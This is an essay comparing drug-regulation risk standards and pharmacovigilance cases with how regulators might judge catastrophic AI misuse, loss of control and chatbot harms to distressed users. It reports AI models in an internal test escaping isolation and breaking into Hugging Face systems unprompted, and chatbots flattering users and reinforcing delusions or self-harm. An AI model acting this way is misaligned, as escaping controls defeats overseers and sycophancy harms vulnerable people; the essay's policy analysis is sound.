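# Rare Drug Side Effects and Single AI Catastrophes: How Much Risk Should Approval Accept?

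## Why compare drug side effects with AI catastrophes?

In most countries, a company may not sell a new medicine until a government regulator approves it. Some well-known AI researchers want a similar rule for the most capable AI models that would require developers to show a model is safe before releasing it. In medicine, though, regulators call a drug safe when they expect it to do its patients much more good than harm, even if they also expect it to kill a few of them.

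This standard seems reasonable for some AI harms and strange for others. A chatbot that occasionally gives a user bad medical advice resembles a drug with a side effect. An AI system that helps someone release a deadly virus, or that shuts down a country's power grid against the wishes of the people running it, is more like a nuclear reactor that has an accident or a chemical plant that explodes. Governments regulate reactors and chemical plants quite differently from drugs.

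### What drug approval requires and what it tolerates

A company that wants to sell a medicine must test it in the laboratory and in animals, then in people, and give the results to the regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the FDA's reviewers find the evidence too weak, or the harms too large for the benefit, the company cannot sell the drug. After approval, doctors, patients and companies continue to report suspected harms, a practice known as pharmacovigilance, and the regulator can add warnings or withdraw the drug.

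The United States adopted this arrangement after a mass poisoning in 1937. A company had sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an antibacterial drug, without checking whether the solvent was poisonous. The solvent killed more than 100 people. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. So even the drug system began with a single event that killed many people, but that event was small enough that the country could study it and change the rules.

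Penicillin is an everyday example of a risk that drug regulators accept. A small number of people are violently allergic to it and can die within an hour of a dose. In *Nature and Extent of Penicillin Side-Reactions*, Idsøe, Guthe and colleagues (1968) estimated 1.5 to 2 deaths for every 100,000 patients treated, or 150 to 200 for every ten million. The rate today is probably lower, since doctors now routinely ask about allergies. Regulators still allow penicillin because bacterial infections would kill far more of those ten million patients without it.

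Deaths from rare drug side effects happen one at a time, which makes the risk much easier to accept. One patient's reaction does not make the next patient's more likely, and each death leaves a record that doctors can count and investigate. Someone who survives a first reaction can avoid the drug from then on. The person who takes the risk is also usually the one who stands to benefit from the treatment.

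### Catastrophic AI failure, misuse and loss of control

A catastrophic AI failure is one event, or one chain of linked events, in which an AI system contributes to mass death or comparable damage. The AI system need not be the only cause. A terrorist who gets help from a chatbot, for example, still needs materials and somewhere to work. The definition excludes harm that accumulates from many unconnected incidents, however large the total. If a chatbot gave a million people slightly worse medical advice, the combined damage might exceed that of a bombing, but it would not count as a catastrophic failure.

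Such a failure could come about through misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to do harm. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, from the research organisation GovAI, deals mainly with non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, who might use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, the risk-assessment teams at the British and American government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible concern, as do developers in reports on their own models. But calling an attack credible does not give its probability, and a drug reviewer who knew only that a fatal reaction was credible would ask for more data.

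The other route is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and causes harm before they can stop it. A minor case has already occurred. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how models in an internal cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them and, without being told to, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

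Misuse and loss of control describe how harm starts, and "catastrophic" describes how large it becomes, so either of the first two may cause only minor harm. Misuse can also turn into loss of control. For example, a criminal might use an AI agent to attack one company, then be unable to stop it when it spreads to hospitals and power stations the criminal never meant to attack.

### Individual risk and societal risk

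Specialists in industrial safety measure danger in two ways. Individual risk is the chance per year that an activity kills a given person. Societal risk is the chance per year that it kills many people in one event. Drug regulators work mostly with something like individual risk, the chance that a given patient suffers a given harm. Both measures matter for a reactor or a chemical plant.

Imagine a city of one million people. Everyone in it takes a medicine that each year kills one user in a million, with each death independent of the others. Next to the city stands a plant that has a one-in-a-million chance each year of an accident that would kill every inhabitant. For any one resident the two dangers are equal, because the medicine and the plant each carry an individual risk of one in a million per year. The average number of deaths is equal too:

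- medicine: 1,000,000 people × 1/1,000,000 = 1 death per year
- plant: 1/1,000,000 chance × 1,000,000 deaths = 1 death per year

The societal risks are very different. If "many people" means a thousand or more, the chance that the medicine kills that many in one event is practically zero, while the chance that the plant does is one in a million per year.

The two dangers also differ in how much the city can learn about them from experience. After ten years the medicine will have killed about ten people, and the city's doctors will have a fair idea of how dangerous it is. The plant has about a 99.999% chance of killing nobody in that time. A plant ten times as dangerous would still have about a 99.99% chance, so ten years without a death would give the city almost no evidence about which kind of plant it had.

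Real medicines are less simple than the one in the example. One bad product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed many people in a few weeks, so drugs carry some societal risk as well. But most of what a drug regulator deals with is like the medicine in the example, while a catastrophic AI failure is like the plant.

### Marcus and Hinton: treat AI like a new drug

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, made the drug comparison before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, testifying alongside Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Asked what rules Congress should write, Marcus first recommended a safety review like the FDA's before wide deployment, arguing that somebody ought to check a product before it reaches 100 million people. He also wanted an agency to monitor systems after release, with the authority to recall them. Together these proposals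 come close to the whole system for regulating drugs, which combines approval before sale with monitoring afterward, known as pharmacovigilance.

The harms Marcus described to the senators included persuasive falsehoods, bad medical advice and a chatbot's part in a user's suicide. He also listed election manipulation, which harms a whole society. But many of these harms affect people individually, and an agency could in principle count them, so the analogy with medicine was fairly natural.

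Geoffrey Hinton has applied the same comparison to much larger dangers. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since. In an episode of the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* released on 6 October 2026, Hinton called for an FDA-style approval system for AI, as Shibu reported in *He Helped Create Modern AI* (2026), an *Entrepreneur* article. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the episode, Hinton pointed out that nobody can simply invent a drug and put it on the market. The company has to persuade the FDA first, at a cost of about a billion dollars, and Hinton thought AI developers should face at least that requirement.

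The idea seems to have come up, or at least gained force, at a closed briefing for US senators that Hinton had recently attended. Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), a longer Chinese account of the interview, presents the proposal as reversing the burden of proof: developers, who now tend to release a model and see what happens, would have to supply the evidence beforehand. Hinton was not asking for AI development to stop, which he thinks will not happen because the technology is so useful and profitable. But he guessed that only a year or two remained before matters became much worse, partly because people already use AI to improve AI.

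IT之家 notes that OpenAI had just held back its latest model after tests raised doubts about whether it would follow instructions and stay within its permissions. OpenAI made that decision itself, whereas under Hinton's proposal a regulator would have the final say.

This argument is strong on who should carry the burden of proof but much weaker on how much risk the regulator should accept once the evidence is in, and the drug comparison tends to blur the two questions. FDA reviewers can weigh a drug's harms because trials and later reports supply rates, but no such rates exist for loss of control of AI. In September 2026, Hinton called the risk of losing control significant and said that experts were guessing at the odds (Wood, *Godfather of AI joins calls to slow artificial intelligence*, 2026). One could therefore agree with him that developers must prove safety before release and still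 doubt that a drug reviewer's way of judging the proof would work.

### The rival comparison: treat AI like nuclear material and dangerous germs

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned US policy paper, starts from different precedents. It mainly proposes a common hazard scale for AI models, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together define the levels and decide which safeguards each requires. They would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

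The proposal copies two existing scales. The Department of Energy categorizes its nuclear facilities by how far the damage from an accident could reach, whether only the immediate surroundings, the rest of the site, or the public beyond it. Biosafety levels, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention helps to set, run from 1, for microbes that do not normally make healthy adults ill, to 4, for viruses such as Ebola. On both scales, officials start with the harm the material could do if it escaped, so a laboratory that works with Ebola needs the strictest containment even if it has never infected anybody.

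The timing of the checks also differs. Hinton's proposal focuses on the moment before release. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that a team of federal examiners work inside the leading AI companies and review safeguards while models are still being built, much as federal supervisors already do at large banks and nuclear plants. The Hugging Face break-in supports this arrangement, because the models responsible were undergoing an internal test, and a check at release would have come too late. A faithful copy of drug regulation would also cover testing, though, because an American company must apply to the FDA before it first gives an experimental drug to people, and the FDA can halt the trial.

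The two comparisons overlap in other places. The framework's section on military AI calls for documented risk assessments and independent testing before deployment, which is close to what Marcus and Hinton want for AI in general. Both approaches take the final judgement away from the developer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Congress is considering bills along these lines, including the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model.

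Neither approach specifies how much remaining risk is acceptable. The framework would match safeguards to hazards but sets no limit on how likely a disaster may be once the safeguards are in place. Hinton's proposal would require developers to convince a regulator but doesn't specify what should count as convincing. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified the same problem. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which it published, lists ten gaps in AI regulation, starting with the need to "define the harms and acceptable risks".

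The choice of comparison affects how a regulator would assess an AI system. A regulator following the drug model would estimate the system's expected harm, weigh it against the benefits, and approve the system if the benefits were clearly larger. Under the nuclear model, the regulator would ask what the worst single accident could be and require safeguards to match, perhaps with a limit on the accident's probability, however useful the system was. Which method should regulators use to decide how much risk of a catastrophic AI failure is acceptable?

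## How do drug regulators accept rare serious harms, and how do they find them?

Drug regulators have no fixed limit on how many patients a medicine may harm. They weigh each medicine's harms against its benefits, and they often approve a medicine knowing that its trials were too small to reveal the rarest side effects. They find these side effects later, when many more people take the drug and doctors report problems.

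### Weighing benefits against harms

Any drug can be followed by an adverse event, which is any harm that occurs in someone who has taken the drug, whether or not the drug caused it. Regulators weigh a drug's expected harms against its expected benefits in a benefit-risk assessment. The FDA's guidance for drug companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), describes this assessment as a case-specific decision.

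The FDA accepts more risk from a drug for a deadly disease than from one for a mild complaint. It also accepts more when existing treatments have failed the patients, and less when safer drugs for the same condition are already on the market. It is especially cautious about preventive medicines, because the people who take them may be healthy. The FDA may refuse a drug that helps only modestly, or helps only some patients, if nobody can predict who will suffer a serious side effect, even though some patients would accept the risk.

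Reviewers can also change the balance of benefits and risks before they decide. They can approve the drug only for the patients who gain most from it, or at a lower dose. They can require a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. For more dangerous drugs, they can require a restricted programme that, for example, lets only registered doctors prescribe the drug, and only to registered patients. In a few cases, such as opioids and vaccines, the FDA also counts risks to people other than the patient.

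The agency acknowledges that some uncertainty will remain when it decides whether to approve a drug, and gives the frequency of rare serious adverse events as an example. Reviewers therefore have to weigh a harm whose size they don't know and which they may not even know exists.

### Why trials miss rare harms

Companies choose the size of their trials mainly to show that a drug works, which usually takes far fewer patients than finding its rare side effects. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) counted how many people had taken each of 200 new medicines before the European Union approved it between 2000 and 2010. The median was 1,708 people for standard medicines and 438 for orphan medicines, which treat rare diseases.

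Suppose that none of those 1,708 people suffered a particular harm. This does not show that the risk is zero, but it does limit how large the risk is likely to be, and statisticians have a shortcut for working out the limit. If each patient independently has a probability p of being harmed, the chance that one patient escapes is 1 − p, and the chance that all n patients escape is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The limit is the value of p at which a clean result would be only 5% likely:

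- (1 − p)^n = 0.05
- n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
- for small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n

According to the rule of three, if an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n. If a study of 1,708 patients finds no cases of a particular harm, the bound is 3/1,708, or about 1 in 570. The company can then say with reasonable confidence that the drug causes that harm in fewer than 1 in 570 patients, but it can't say much about whether the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

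The same formula gives the chance of missing a harm altogether. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the chance that none of 1,708 patients is harmed is 0.9999^1,708, or about 84%. The table repeats the calculation for other sizes, using more recent medians from *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026), which did the same count for 498 medicines that the EU approved between 2011 and 2023.

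| Group | People studied | Upper bound on risk if no case occurs | Chance of seeing no case if the true risk is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orphan medicines, 2011–2023 | 333 | 1 in 111 | 97% |
| Standard medicines, 2000–2010 | 1,708 | 1 in 569 | 84% |
| Vaccines, 2011–2023 | 9,772 | 1 in 3,257 | 38% |
| Imaginary large trial | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% |

Trials are not growing towards the size in that last row. Bouwman and colleagues found a median of 1,787 people for standard medicines, close to the earlier figure. But orphan medicines now make up about a third of approvals and lower the overall median, which was roughly 1,900 in 2011 and has mostly stayed below 900 since 2017.

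Even these numbers overstate how thoroughly a drug has been tested, because they include anyone who took a single dose. For long-term medicines that treat non-life-threatening conditions, an international guideline recommends that at least 300 patients take the drug for six months and at least 100 for a year. The guideline gives no reasons for these numbers. If 100 patients complete a year and none suffers a given harm, the risk of that harm could still be as high as 3% under the rule of three.

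Even when a patient taking a drug falls ill, that doesn't show the drug was the cause, since most illnesses also occur without any drug. Duijnhoven and colleagues calculate that to show that a drug doubles the rate of an illness that normally strikes 1 person in 5,000, a company would need about 118,000 patients taking the drug and as many not taking it. They give the diabetes drug rosiglitazone as an example. A 2007 analysis that pooled many trials suggested that it raised the odds of a heart attack by about 43%. Since roughly 36 in 10,000 patients in the comparison groups had heart attacks, a single trial would have needed some 60,000 people to confirm the increase.

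Regulators could demand trials of that size for every drug, but the trials would be very expensive, and sick people would wait longer for drugs that mostly turn out to be worth having. Slightly larger trials might not make drugs much safer. Six of the medicines in Duijnhoven and colleagues' sample later lost their approval or had it suspended, and the median number of people in their trials was higher than for the rest (2,161 against 1,694). Six medicines are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result is consistent with the arithmetic, because both medians are far below 30,000.

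So regulators approve many drugs on condition that the company keeps looking for harms. Bouwman and colleagues found that 82% of the medicines they examined came with plans for extra safety monitoring or studies after approval. But Duijnhoven and colleagues cite an American review which found that companies often made slow progress on such studies, or none.

### Reports from doctors and patients

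The oldest form of pharmacovigilance is the spontaneous report of a suspected side effect, which a doctor, patient or company sends to the regulator to be added to a database. Nobody knows how many cases go unreported, and the database does not record how many people took the drug safely, so analysts cannot calculate the rate of a side effect from the reports alone.

They compare reports with other reports instead. If one drug's reports mention liver failure far more often than other drugs' reports do, the drug deserves a closer look. This is disproportionality analysis. Imagine a database of a million reports, of which 2,000 concern a new drug:

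| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of anything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 1,980 | 2,000 |
| All other drugs | 998 | 997,002 | 998,000 |

Liver failure appears in 20 of the new drug's 2,000 reports (1%) and in 998 of the other 998,000 reports (0.1%). Dividing the first share by the second gives a proportional reporting ratio of 10. Many analysts also calculate a reporting odds ratio, which here is (20/998) ÷ (1,980/997,002), or about 10.1. The two ratios are nearly equal when the harm makes up a small share of all reports.

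Analysts then need a rule for which ratios to investigate. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Disproportionality analysis of drug-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*, required at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2 with a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 (a check against chance), and a reporting odds ratio whose 95% confidence interval was entirely above 1. The imaginary drug passes easily, with an interval of about 6.5 to 15.7 and a chi-squared statistic of about 159.

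Lin and colleagues found 6,864 reports of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection, in the FDA's database for 2004 to 2024. Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, was the main suspect in 1,848 of them. Its reporting odds ratio for PML was 40.7 and its proportional reporting ratio was 40.26. Together, these ratios imply that about 1.1% of all natalizumab reports concern PML, compared with roughly 0.03% of reports for other drugs.

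Doctors who have read a warning about a drug look harder for the harm and report it more readily, so a ratio of 40 does not mean that natalizumab makes PML 40 times as likely. The method also picks up drugs that may not cause the harm. Prednisolone, a common steroid, passed Lin and colleagues' tests for a signal. It might cause some cases, but doctors also give it to many patients whose illness or other treatment already puts them at risk of PML. In all, 54 drugs produced a signal, and somebody then has to investigate each one with better data.

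The bigger weakness is that most side effects are never reported to the authorities. The review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a 2006 systematic review by Hazell and Shakir that put under-reporting at about 94%. Even severe reactions often go unreported. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, which is usually caused by a drug, the skin comes away in sheets. Canadian hospitals treated 674 episodes of it over six years, but the national monitoring programme received reports of only about 4% of them.

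### Searching health records

Regulators can find some harms that nobody reported by searching medical records themselves. The FDA's Sentinel Initiative does this with anonymised health records. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and several large American healthcare organisations run a similar system for vaccines, the Vaccine Safety Datalink. The partners update its data on vaccinations and hospital visits every week. Because the records include people who stayed well, researchers can calculate how often a harm occurs and compare that with the rate in people who did not get the product.

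Searching medical records matters most when the suspected side effect is a common illness. A doctor may well suspect a new drug when a patient taking it gets an extremely rare brain infection, but probably won't when a 65-year-old diabetic patient has a heart attack. Individual reports, however many, could not have settled whether rosiglitazone caused heart attacks. Records can show an excess of cases that no single doctor could notice, but people who take a drug often differ from those who don't, and researchers can never fully remove the effect of those differences.

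### RotaShield: a risk of about 1 in 10,000

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children. In the late 1990s, it hospitalised about 50,000 American children a year and killed about 20. Worldwide, it killed around 600,000 a year. In August 1998, the United States licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against it.

Five of the 10,054 infants vaccinated in the trials developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides inside the next and can block it, compared with one of 4,633 infants in the comparison groups, according to the CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, published in July 1999. The rate was about twice as high with the vaccine, but with so few cases the difference could easily have been chance. Researchers later estimated a risk equivalent to about one extra case among 10,054 vaccinated infants, so the trials were too small to show whether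 the vaccine caused intussusception. The company listed it on the package insert as a possible side effect, and the CDC's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring.

By 7 July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 cases to the national vaccine database. This number was not obviously alarming. Infants had received about 1.5 million doses, and in New York intussusception had put about 51 infants in hospital for every 100,000 infant-years (one infant-year is one infant observed for a year). The calculation for the week after each dose is short:

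- 1,500,000 doses × 7 days ≈ 29,000 infant-years
- 29,000 × 51/100,000 ≈ 15 cases expected without any effect of the vaccine

Eleven of the reported cases began within a week of a dose given before June, fewer than the 15 expected by chance. But the CDC knew that doctors leave many cases unreported. If they had reported only half, the true number would be 22, which would make the vaccine look dangerous. The timing was also suspicious, since 12 of the 15 infants with reported cases fell ill within a week of a dose.

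The CDC then examined records. At Kaiser Permanente, a healthcare provider in northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 314 per 100,000 infant-years, against 45 in infants who had never had the vaccine. In Minnesota the rate after vaccination was 292. The post-vaccination rates were based on only one affected infant at Kaiser and three in Minnesota, and neither result was statistically significant.

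The CDC recommended a pause anyway. More data would arrive within months, and the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country, so waiting would do American children little harm. This was also a benefit-risk judgement, and it did not depend on any single piece of evidence being statistically significant.

Later evidence supported the pause in RotaShield vaccinations. Iskander, Haber and colleagues reported for the CDC in 2004 that, by the end of 1999, the database held 112 cases that had begun before mid-August. Most of the additional infants had presumably fallen ill before the pause, but nobody reported their cases until the vaccine was in the news. A national study then found that the odds of intussusception were about 22 times higher than normal between 3 and 14 days after the first dose. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* (Yen, Healy and colleagues,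 2016) puts the resulting risk at one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, while another review, *Rotavirus Vaccines*, gives a range from 1 in 9,474 to 1 in 4,670. The manufacturer recalled RotaShield, and in October 1999 the CDC's advisers withdrew their recommendation.

It is less clear that this was the right outcome for the rest of the world. In a country where rotavirus killed many children, a vaccine with a 1-in-10,000 risk of a treatable bowel condition could have prevented far more deaths than it caused. Many public-health experts wanted to evaluate the vaccine in such countries, but some governments were reluctant to test a product withdrawn in the United States.

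For the next two vaccines, Rotarix and RotaTeq, the FDA required trials large enough to rule out a risk like RotaShield's. Each trial included more than 60,000 infants, making them some of the largest that any company has run before approval, and neither found a link with intussusception. Later monitoring did find one, of roughly 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants. Even if all 60,000 infants in a trial had received the vaccine, a risk that small would have produced no more than about four extra cases, too few for the trial to detect.

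Regulators kept both vaccines because by then they could compare the harm with the benefit directly. Yen and colleagues report that, among children born in Mexico in a single year, Rotarix would prevent about 663 deaths and 11,551 hospital stays by age five, and cause about 2 deaths and 41 hospital stays.

### Natalizumab: a drug that came back

The FDA approved natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, for multiple sclerosis in November 2004. The disease can leave people permanently disabled. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* from March 2005, the drug cut relapses by 66% compared with a placebo. The FDA used its accelerated procedure, which gets drugs for serious diseases to patients sooner, and required the company to continue the trials for a second year. At the time of approval, about 1,100 patients with multiple sclerosis had taken natalizumab for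 a year or more, and none had developed PML.

On 18 February 2005 the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, told the FDA that one patient in the continuing trials had died of PML and a second had the disease. Sales stopped before the end of the month. Roughly 8,000 people had received the drug, but PML almost never occurs in people with normal immune systems, and doctors did not know it to occur in multiple sclerosis. Two cases were enough because there was no background rate to subtract, whereas 15 had not been enough with RotaShield.

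The company then re-examined its trial patients, and the count rose to three. The drug's 2006 label, which Hughes quotes in a presentation on the European Medicines Agency's website, lists two cases among 1,869 patients with multiple sclerosis and one among 1,043 with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. The combined rate is about 1 in 1,000.

Natalizumab returned in June 2006 with restrictions, which the FDA listed that month in *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*. The drug was now for patients whom other treatments had failed, and they were to take it without other multiple sclerosis drugs. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle it. Each patient had to join a register, have a brain scan before the first dose, and see a doctor after three months, six months and every six months from then on.

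The risk of PML from natalizumab turned out to be higher than 1 in 1,000. The FDA's *New risk factor for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2012) reports 201 cases among about 96,582 patients by January 2012, or 2.1 per 1,000. *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025) cites the manufacturer's figure of 3.43 per 1,000 by February 2024.

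This is consistent with the rule of three, which bounds the risk only for the length of treatment that patients actually had. With no cases among 1,100 patients, the risk should have been below 3/1,100, or 2.7 per 1,000, but those patients had mostly taken the drug for one or two years. PML usually develops later, and in Lin and colleagues' data the median delay for natalizumab was 44 months. A trial ten times as large but just as short would still have given a misleadingly low figure.

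Doctors also learned from those later cases which patients were most at risk. PML comes from a common virus that most carriers never notice, and by 2012 a blood test could show whether a patient had been exposed to it. The risk was 11 per 1,000 for patients who had been exposed, had taken natalizumab for more than two years, and had taken other immune-suppressing drugs before it. Glenn and colleagues put the risk for patients with a negative test at about 1 in 10,000. Doctors can now keep most of the benefit and avoid most of the danger by choosing patients carefully and repeating the test. The restricted programme, TOUCH, could have enforced this better. *The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticises it for not requiring doctors to report the test result to the company, or even to tell the patient.

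The FDA allows natalizumab with an overall PML risk of about 34 in 10,000, while a risk of about 1 in 10,000 ended RotaShield's use in the United States. PML is also the worse harm, since it often kills or disables, whereas all 15 infants in the first RotaShield reports recovered. A single limit on acceptable risk could not have produced both decisions. They differ because of who takes each product and what they stand to gain. An adult with multiple sclerosis may be losing the ability to walk, while a healthy American infant was very unlikely to die of rotavirus.

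### How long discovery takes

RotaShield was on the market for less than a year, and natalizumab's first period on the market lasted about three months. Most safety problems take longer to find. Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010 (summarised in Medical Xpress, 2017). Over a median of 11.7 years, 32% of the medicines had at least one new safety event. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety announcements and 3 withdrawals. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

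That figure measures when the regulator acted, which may be well after the first patients were harmed, and it covers all new safety problems, both common and rare. The wait is much longer for some drugs. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites an older finding that only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction.

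*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* reports that 36 of 52 cancer drugs with accelerated approval had a later safety action, with a median of 2.2 years to the first. The FDA approved these drugs on less evidence, so more remained to be discovered.

About a third of new medicines proved to have a problem that the reviewers had not fully recognised, but only 3 of the 222 medicines in Downing and colleagues' study left the market. In most cases the regulator added a warning and doctors kept using the drug, presumably with more care.

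### What the method needs in order to work

Regulators can afford to approve drugs before they know all the harms because most medicines share five features:

- Many people take the drug separately. Each patient is one more trial in the statistical sense, so evidence builds up to a level that no study before approval could reach. RotaShield's risk became measurable only after more than a million doses.
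- The outcomes are roughly independent, as the rule of three assumes. PML, for instance, does not spread from patient to patient.
- Somebody can recognise the harm and connect it with the drug. Two cases of PML were enough because the disease is so rare. Heart attacks are common, so the danger of rosiglitazone came to light only when researchers pooled many trials.
- Each event does limited damage. One case of PML kills or disables one patient. The United States found out about RotaShield at the cost of roughly a hundred sick infants, which is a serious price, but one that a country can survive and learn from.
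- There is time to correct the mistake. When the first cases appear, most of the people who would eventually take the drug have not yet done so, and regulators can still protect them.

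## Which AI failures behave like drug side effects, and which do not?

Chatbots that harm individual users come close to having all five of these features. Catastrophic misuse and loss of control have few of them.

| | Harm to individual users | Catastrophic misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many separate trials | Yes, hundreds of millions of users | Ordinary users reveal little about attackers | A million copies may amount to one trial |
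| Independent outcomes | Mostly, within one version of the chatbot | No, attackers can share methods | No, copies share flaws and can influence each other |
| Recognisable harm | Partly | Often not before the attack | Uncertain |
| Limited damage per event | Yes | No | No |
| Time to correct | Yes, if the company runs the model itself | Not once attackers have their own copy | No, by definition |

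### Chatbots and users in distress

Several people, often teenagers, have killed themselves after confiding in chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). Other users have become deluded during long conversations, believing for example that the chatbot was conscious. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues suspect that chatbots feed such delusions because they tend to agree with their users and flatter them (*An Echo Chamber of One*, 2026).

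OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many people show signs of serious distress while using ChatGPT. The company had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so small percentages translate into large numbers of people each week:

- possible signs of psychosis or mania: 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people
- explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent: 0.15%, or about 1.2 million
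- signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT: 0.15%, or about 1.2 million

Some people belong to more than one group, so the numbers can't simply be added. But they show how much data a regulator would have. A harm that affected one user in a million each week would affect about 800 people a week. A typical drug trial would almost certainly miss a side effect that rare.

These figures do not measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed. In drug safety terms, they are closer to counts of adverse events than of side effects, since people also become psychotic or suicidal without using a chatbot. Au Yeung and colleagues note that nobody has yet established that chatbots cause psychosis, and that no outsider has checked OpenAI's estimates. Individual cases are hard to interpret too. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*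 describes the chatbot as one of several interacting factors in the patient's deterioration rather than the main cause of the psychosis.

Drug regulators had the same trouble with rosiglitazone and heart attacks. The remedy in both cases is to compare people who were exposed with similar people who weren't. AI companies can do this more easily than drug companies, because they can give different versions of a chatbot to randomly chosen users. OpenAI ran such a comparison before it updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. One version did best because users came back to it more often, which was the wrong outcome to measure for detecting harm. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone warned that this version was too flattering, but managers released it anyway. OpenAI withdrew it soon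 after, when users complained.

OpenAI had also not been looking for the right outcome elsewhere. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the company's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child abuse material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress, so they missed how often disturbing conversations were happening.

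Distress is hard to detect reliably because it appears in so few messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 100 in every million. In a million messages, a detector that caught 99% of these and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the rest would flag 99 real cases and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than a tenth of its alarms would be correct. A slightly different detector could give a very different count. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with these.

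The harm is also less clear-cut than a brain infection. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether the chatbot's replies in such conversations were acceptable, they agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time. A test of single replies could also miss harm that builds up slowly, much as natalizumab's short trials missed most of its risk. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a paper on chatbot safety, describes users who drift into delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

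OpenAI reports that an update to its GPT-5 model cut unsatisfactory replies in conversations about psychosis, mania and suicide by about 65%. The company did not say how common such replies had been in ordinary use, so people outside the company cannot work out how many distressed users still get a bad answer.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 39% improvement in safe responses on difficult suicide and self-harm tests spanning several conversations, but gives no new estimate of how many users are in distress. In October 2026 the company said that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that under 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). A regulator would also need these exposure figures, but they don't measure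 harm.

Mengesha and colleagues explain why a regulator needs both. The number of reported incidents can rise because chatbots have become more dangerous, because more people use them, or because journalists are paying more attention. Reports of RotaShield's side effects also jumped after the vaccine got into the news. In a public incident database, Mengesha and colleagues counted 2 conversations for 2024, and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, in which an AI system had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. Most of the increase presumably came from a few entries that each covered many conversations, including one based on OpenAI's statement about its own users, since chatbots surely did not become thousands of times as dangerous in a year.

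Most of these problems and their solutions are familiar from drug safety. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* calls for a public register where patients, families and health professionals could report harm from chatbots, as they already can for drugs. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) proposes dividing incident counts by a measure of use and correcting them for late reports and surges of public interest. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) would give adults and adolescents separate baselines, because a long session may be healthy for one group but a warning sign for the other.

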